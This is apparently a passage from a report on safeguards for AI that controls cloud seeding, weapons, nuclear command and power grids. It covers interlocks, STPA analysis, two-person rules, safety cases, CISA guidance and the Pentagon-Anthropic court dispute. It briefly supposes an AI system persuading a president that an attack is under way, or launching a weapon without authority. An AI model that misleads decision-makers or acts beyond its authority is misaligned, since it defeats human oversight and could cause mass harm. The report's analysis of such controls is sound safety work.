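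During a storm, instruments can measure rainfall and river levels, but not how much cloud seeding would add to a flood. Stopping a seeding flight is also a weak fallback, because it does not remove the particles already in the cloud or prevent the rain that would have fallen anyway.

A rule for when a weapon may fire at an unidentified aircraft would have to depend on hostile intent, which radar cannot measure. There is no safe default either, because firing could kill an airliner's passengers and holding fire could let an attacker kill a ship's crew. Designers can still limit things they can measure, such as where a weapon may fire, how many shots it may take and when it may operate. A limit on area would have kept Patriot from firing at distant aircraft in 2003, but the friendly aircraft it shot down were within its range.

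When designers cannot measure a safety condition directly, they use a substitute. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the aircraft allowed it only when switches detected weight on the wheels. After a soft landing in a crosswind, the switches did not activate, and the interlock blocked the reverse thrust that the pilots needed. The pilots expected it to work and increased engine power, which pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

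Cloud seeders also use substitute measures of danger to decide when to stop. Under Idaho Power's *Cloud Seeding Program Suspension Criteria* (2025), the company stops seeding if the mountain snow holds too much water. The limit on 1 January is 95 per cent of the average for 1 April, and it rises to 140 per cent of that average by 1 April. In the Payette river basin, the company also stops if any of four river gauges reaches its flood level or is likely to within 24 hours. Severe weather warnings stop seeding too, and the company must stop immediately even if an operation has begun.

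The Desert Research Institute (DRI) in Nevada has similar rules, but leaves some of them to a meteorologist's discretion. Its *Cloud Seeding Safety Guidelines* cover avalanche danger, high winds and holiday traffic on mountain highways. According to its *Cloud Seeding Operations Criteria*, the rules for stopping always override the rules for starting, just as the safety check takes priority in Simplex.

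Operators do apply such rules. AP's *Cloud Seeding Suspended in Wyoming’s Wind River Range* reports a suspension because of deep snow, and KABC reports one in Southern California after two large storms. But the snowpack limit doesn't cover every flood risk. *A Proposal for a Change in Winter Snowpack Suspension Criteria*, which concerns seeding in Utah, points out that years with little snow can also bring floods, though usually only in more unusual weather.

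At present these rules are mostly procedures, the weakest kind of remedy. An operator who gave a program control of the seeding equipment could enforce the fixed limits with an interlock. If the snowpack passed its limit, the interlock would cut power to the release mechanism, whatever the program commanded. Rules that depend on a meteorologist's judgement would be harder to enforce this way.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

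Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks engineers pay too much attention to broken parts. Traditional safety analysis divides a system into components, estimates how often each fails and combines the results. This works if the components fail independently and behave the same way together as they do alone. In one of her examples, a manufacturer calculated that a battery cell on an airliner would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

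In other accidents, every component does what its designers specified. Leveson describes a US Navy pilot who was told to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile as a test. An antenna was in the dummy's way, and the software was programmed to choose another missile if the selected one was badly placed, so it fired a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew about this feature. Making the software more reliable would not have prevented the accident, because the software was following its instructions.

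Leveson therefore treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, has to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident means that its commands or its information were inadequate. Her method of analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control loops, including the people and organisations involved.
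3. Look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

In the third step, the analyst checks each command for four types of unsafe action. A seeding controller that can start and stop generators on the ground might produce these:

| Type of unsafe action | Example | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to give a needed command | The program does not stop the generators when forecasters expect a river to flood | The river forecast stops the generators directly |
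| Giving a command that is unsafe | It starts them when the snowpack is above its limit | A lock cuts off their power above the limit |
| Giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts them before checking the wind, and the particles drift into another valley | The generators stay locked until a new wind reading arrives |
| Continuing too long or stopping too soon | It keeps them running after the storm warms and the snow turns to rain | Each command expires after ten minutes unless the program renews it |

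Each entry should describe the real circumstances, not the controller's information about them. For example, an entry might read "The program starts the generators when the snowpack is above its limit." In the fourth step, the analyst looks for reasons this might happen. A sensor might be buried, or the program might be using last month's figures. A manager might also have raised the limit because customers were complaining about lost flights, which an analysis of broken equipment alone would miss.

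Leveson and Thomas report that in all the comparisons so far, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. Leveson invented the method, so this claim needs independent support. They also say the four types are provably complete, but an analyst may still miss some of the circumstances. A team that forgot the valley outside the city when listing hazards would probably never ask whether seeding could flood it. STPA also doesn't give probabilities, so the team needs another way to decide which problems to fix first.

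### Nuclear weapons: always and never

A reservoir monitor can act early because opening the gates too soon usually wastes only water. Nuclear weapons have no similarly safe way to err, because they must always work when the president orders their use and never explode otherwise. Engineers call this the always/never requirement.

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and a switch that the crew had left in the safe position prevented a nuclear explosion. Parker Jones, an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, later wrote that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed the switch. Newer American weapons are better protected. Their strong links keep the firing circuit disconnected until they receive a signal too complicated for a stray current to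 imitate. Their weak links are essential parts that a fire destroys before it can damage the strong links, so the weapon cannot explode.

Other measures guard against misuse by people. In the early 1960s the United States began to fit nuclear weapons in Europe with coded locks, called permissive action links, so that the troops guarding them could not use them without a code from higher command. Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle or launch a weapon alone.

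Requiring two officers to turn their launch keys together makes a wrongful launch much less likely, but slightly raises the chance that a valid order won't be carried out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly turning a key and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to turn it after a valid order. If their errors are independent, adding the second officer cuts the chance of a wrongful launch to one in a million and raises the chance of failing to carry out a valid order from 1 to about 2 per cent.

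Military commanders have sometimes resisted safeguards that could slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command kept the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that the locks would not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

These measures don't protect against a valid order given for a bad reason. If an AI system persuaded a president that an attack was under way, the president's order would come with the right codes and two officers would turn their keys. The measures would be more useful against an AI system that tried to launch a weapon without authority, provided it had no access to the codes. Giving the keys to two copies of one AI model would not serve the purpose of the two-person rule, since both could make the same mistake.

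### Safety cases and standards

Operators also have to convince others that their protections are enough. Testing alone rarely does this, so many industries require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

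For a seeding program, the main claim might be that it will not seed a storm that is about to flood the valley. The operator could support this with tests of the snowpack lock, records of how accurate the river gauges are, and a season in which forecasters checked 500 recommendations and found none dangerous. A critic can then challenge each piece of evidence. Perhaps the gauges freeze in January, or the season had no heavy rain on snow, or the developers have retrained the program since.

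A safety case can also merely confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious hazards. Many of the people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years.

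One remedy is to require suppliers to report failures as well. Leveson and Turner describe a report that contractors had to prepare for US Air Force space systems and keep up to date for the life of each system. It listed the hazards, tests and operating limits, and every safety-related failure during testing and on earlier missions with similar hardware. If AECL's customers had received such a report, the clinic in Texas would have known about the overdose in Hamilton.

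IEC 61508 is the main international functional-safety standard for control systems that people rely on for protection. It has four safety levels. At the highest, a system that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which is far beyond what testing can show. The standard therefore relies heavily on how engineers specify, write and check the software. This approach suits neural networks poorly because their behaviour comes from training data, not a detailed specification. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

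A newer document, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), deals directly with AI and functional safety. It covers both AI inside a safety function and non-AI safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, such as the monitor in the reservoir example. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

### The December 2025 guidance

The most specific official advice on AI in operational technology is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. The agencies ask operators to understand AI, consider whether they need it, set up ways of governing and testing it, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

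CISA advises operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If they use AI, equipment should preferably send data out of the control network, without giving the AI system permanent access to that network. One of CISA's examples is a program that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. The program can only read data, a separate statistical check looks for unusual predictions, and a log records every input and output.

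CISA is more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can worsen before operators notice them. It recommends limiting such control unless a person is in the loop, and setting thresholds at which a system returns to conventional automation or manual operation. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Staff should also learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or what they can see and hear.

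The guidance is voluntary and leaves the hardest engineering to each operator. It doesn't give values for the thresholds, so operators would have to work them out with calculations like the one for the reservoir. In a failure as fast as the Iberian blackout, operators would have to rely on the automatic return to conventional equipment. CISA also warns that international standards for AI mostly concern office computing.

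### Which measures have a record?

Most of these measures are much older than their use with AI, and some transfer more easily than others.

| Measure | Record with earlier systems | Position for AI |
|---|---|---|
| One-way data links | Power stations and other industrial sites use them | CISA recommends one-way transfer |
| Hardware interlocks | Many decades of use, including the Therac-20 | Can work unchanged, because they do not depend on the software |
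| Simple monitor with a fallback | In use on aircraft | Developers have tested it with learned controllers, but few results come from infrastructure |
| Coded locks and two-person rules | In use for nuclear weapons since the 1960s | Could block unauthorised commands, but not bad advice to people with authority |
| STPA | In use in aviation, car making and other industries | Researchers have applied it to AI, but its record there is short |
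| Safety cases | Required in several British industries | Some self-driving car companies have published them, and researchers propose them for other AI |
| Automatic return to conventional control | Common in industrial plants | CISA recommends it, but public evidence from AI in infrastructure is scarce |

The safeguards most likely to work for AI are those that don't depend on how the controller makes decisions. For example, a pressure relief valve opens at the same pressure whether the command that raised the pressure came from a person, an ordinary program or a neural network.

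Measures that depend on understanding the AI are much less proven. Operators can compare a model's outputs with its usual behaviour, but an unusual output may be the correct response to an unusual storm. They can also ask for an explanation of each decision. Researchers are still developing tools for this, and CISA calls it an open question whether such tools would be adequate for operational technology.

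## What do governments and operators allow today?

CISA's guidance on AI is voluntary for operators. Binding rules exist for weather modification, weapons and power grids, but lawmakers and officials wrote most of them without AI in mind. The treaty on weather modification followed a secret attempt to use rain as a weapon.

### Weather

In Operation Popeye, from 1967 to 1972, US Air Force crews seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads through Laos that carried supplies to North Vietnamese troops in the south. The aim was to lengthen the rainy season so that mud and floods would slow the trucks. Defence officials told a closed Senate hearing in 1974 that crews had flown 2,602 missions. Intelligence analysts thought that seeding had increased rainfall by up to 30 per cent in some areas, but they had no unseeded monsoon for comparison, so the figure is not much better than a guess.

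After journalists exposed the operation, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which opened for signature in 1977. Nearly 80 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. The treaty prohibits members from manipulating natural processes as a hostile means of harming one another if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The effects need to meet only one of these criteria. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season.

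A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The complaining member would also have to show that someone's cloud seeding caused the harm, which is extremely difficult when the harm came from rain.

ENMOD explicitly permits peaceful use, so a state would not breach it if a flood-control program saved a city by sending the rain into a neighbouring country without hostile intent. The treaty therefore does not cover specification error. Other international law may make a state responsible for damage across its border, but the victim would still have to prove the cause.

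No treaty requires anyone who cools the planet to prepare for termination shock. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to hold off on geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was enough science to justify it. The request isn't binding, and the United States never joined the convention.

A 1971 US law requires people who modify the weather to report to NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, normally at least ten days before they start. The federal government's own projects are exempt. Anyone who deliberately fails to report can be fined up to $10,000. The rule also covers releasing particles to reflect sunlight. NOAA collects the reports but cannot refuse a project, and the law has no requirements for software that chooses which clouds to seed.

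Some states have gone much further and banned weather modification: Tennessee in 2024, then Florida and Louisiana in 2025. In Florida, offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. A ban removes the dangerous connection, but it doesn't apply to an aircraft seeding clouds upwind in a neighbouring state.

### Autonomous weapons

The main American rule on weapons that can act alone is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense. It requires realistic testing and a design that lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous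 weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in an emergency. Supervised systems such as close-in guns, which defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, don't need the reviews.

The directive binds only the Pentagon, which enforces it through its own chain of command. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. An officer with ten seconds to decide and one with an hour might both meet the requirement.

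It is also unclear how far the directive applies to separate software like Maven, which recommends targets for people to strike with other weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A rule that covers only the weapons may do little about automation bias among people using the targeting software.

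In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can check. Annual reviews suit a technology that changes quickly, but they also let officials loosen the limits every year without a vote in Congress.

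The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Instead of recommending actions, AI would act unless a human vetoed it, or without any possible veto if the monitor could not step in. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This description of current practice can be consistent with the doctrine, which describes a possible future.

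The Pentagon has six principles for responsible AI, set out in a memo that isn't formally binding, and its projects don't always follow them. In October 2026 GAO published a review of ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, operators are unlikely to notice when a system meets conditions that its training did not cover.

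Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill under which, the Arms Control Association reports, autonomous weapons would need:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the system
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
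- testing in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses, which would give investigators of a mistaken strike the kind of records that Fogarty used for the *Vincennes*. But the bill assigns the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons, so the bill is not meant to stop them. It was still unfinished in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for it to include strong limits.

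### Who decides on nuclear use?

Governments have made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons, some much broader than others.

| Text | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use | Biden administration policy, which later presidents can change |
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
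| US defence act for 2025 | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out a president's decision | Statement of policy, without penalties |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI | Recommendation; the United States and Russia voted against it |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | No use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Would bind the US military if enacted |

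The 2022 policy is the broadest of these American commitments because the word "informing" extends it to the assessments that reach a president, as well as the order itself. The 2024 statement and the Senate draft focus on the final decision, so a president who approved a launch because an AI system had mistaken a rocket test for an attack would arguably have complied with both. The draft also leaves out targeting, but Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed a separate bill that would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

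Neither the United States nor China can check whether the other is keeping the 2024 promise. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show what software runs in a bunker. The promise is still useful because it gives officials in both countries grounds to object to a proposal for automatic launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements now need to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. One such safeguard might require officers to see satellite and radar data that has not passed through an AI system.

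After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Such a channel could help if a false alarm led one country to take precautions that the other might mistake for preparations to attack. The channel does not limit what either country may connect to AI.

### Electricity, water and other civil systems

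The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed binding rules on AI in civil infrastructure. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and make human oversight possible, and operators must monitor the systems they use. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies. The Act does not apply to purely military AI.

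These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by other safety laws, such as lifts, they begin on 2 August 2028. The duties generally won't apply to systems that are on the market before the relevant date unless their developers later significantly change the design. A grid company that installs an AI controller in 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

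The Act also leaves unclear which systems count as safety components. Its definition includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, but its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. On that narrower reading, a program that runs the pumps might not be high-risk, although one that monitors for dangerous pressure would be. The Act's rules also apply to each AI system separately, so 20 grid companies could all comply and still all fail from the same fault because they had bought the same model.

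The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the binding rules for the United States grid, under a federal regulator. The rules were voluntary until after the 2003 blackout, when Congress provided for mandatory standards in a 2005 law. Companies can now be fined more than $1 million a day for a violation. Some of the standards address faults that occurred in Ohio before the blackout. For example, companies have to keep trees away from high-voltage lines and have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm system fails.

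The control-room rules are written for a grid operated by trained people, and NERC requires those people to be certified. It has no similar certificate for a program that advises them or acts for them. The standards also focus on the high-voltage grid, so they largely leave out software that adjusts heating in thousands of buildings, even though such software could switch as much power as a large power station produces.

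### The case for moving faster

Supporters of faster adoption argue that waiting is dangerous too. When Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, he said the military's procedures were not keeping up with changes in war. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. The new targeting doctrine goes further, stating that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

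The Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to start operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the Pentagon wants, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

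Hegseth has also applied the argument about delay to defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he instructed commanders on 28 September to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give temporary approval while they finish the paperwork. Lawyers should complete their review of a weapon within ten days of getting the information they need.

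This argument is strong for defences against small drones. Troops can die while they wait for approval, tests against real drones are easy to stage, and a temporary approval can expire. The argument is much weaker for nuclear warning, where a realistic test is impossible and one mistake could start a war. The argument about rivals also doesn't justify skipping checks that catch a weapon's own mistakes, since mistakes such as Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war don't help defeat an enemy.

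Supporters of AI on the grid have similar reasons. Utilities have to replace experienced staff as they retire, while solar power, batteries and data centres make the grid harder to run. A program can also react faster than a person. RAND's simulation of AI-controlled heating in a cold week suggests that refusing to use AI could make blackouts more likely. This is a good reason to try such programs, but a shortage of operators leaves fewer people to take over when the program fails.

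Critics say the June memorandum contains too little restraint. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum does require AI to be reliable and controllable, and it orders the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to draw up standard testing methods. It is unclear whether officials will hold back a system that fails those tests when they are also under orders to speed up adoption.

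### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, went to court over who decides how the military may use a commercial model. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limit on them was stricter.

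The talks broke down in February. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and formally did so on 3 March. The designation bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, but other federal agencies can still use them.

The Pentagon says it cannot depend on a supplier that might stop its product from doing a lawful job. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington agreed by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block such work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

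Anthropic argues that the government retaliated against it for opposing these uses and violated its right to free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. In a separate case about a parallel designation, a judge in California had ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model.

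Anthropic has asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

Meanwhile, the June memorandum had turned much of the Pentagon's position into government policy. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps protect against faulty remote updates, like the one CrowdStrike sent out for its security software, but a supplier may also need permission before it can correct a dangerous fault.

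Both sides have a reasonable engineering argument. A commander can't plan around a model that might refuse a task halfway through an operation. But a developer may know about weaknesses that its customer doesn't, and will be less willing to set limits if it could lose the contract for doing so. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court in October that the designation could discourage AI companies from setting safeguards. A supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard because the Pentagon can buy from a company that agrees. The court ruled on the government's power to exclude a supplier and did not decide whether an AI model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

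### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out fail-safe reviews of how those weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, led such a review for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

Isabelle Williams, who wrote the organisation's proposal, argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also points out that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert, and enough access to trace how an AI system's output could reach a commander.

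A review cannot prove that a warning system would work in an attack, and a government can ignore its findings or keep them secret. But a review could uncover hidden connections, like the wrongly wired alarm at Volk Field, before a crisis, and a government can start one without waiting for its rivals to agree. The review team would have to examine the system again whenever a supplier replaced the model, which at the present pace could happen more than once a year.
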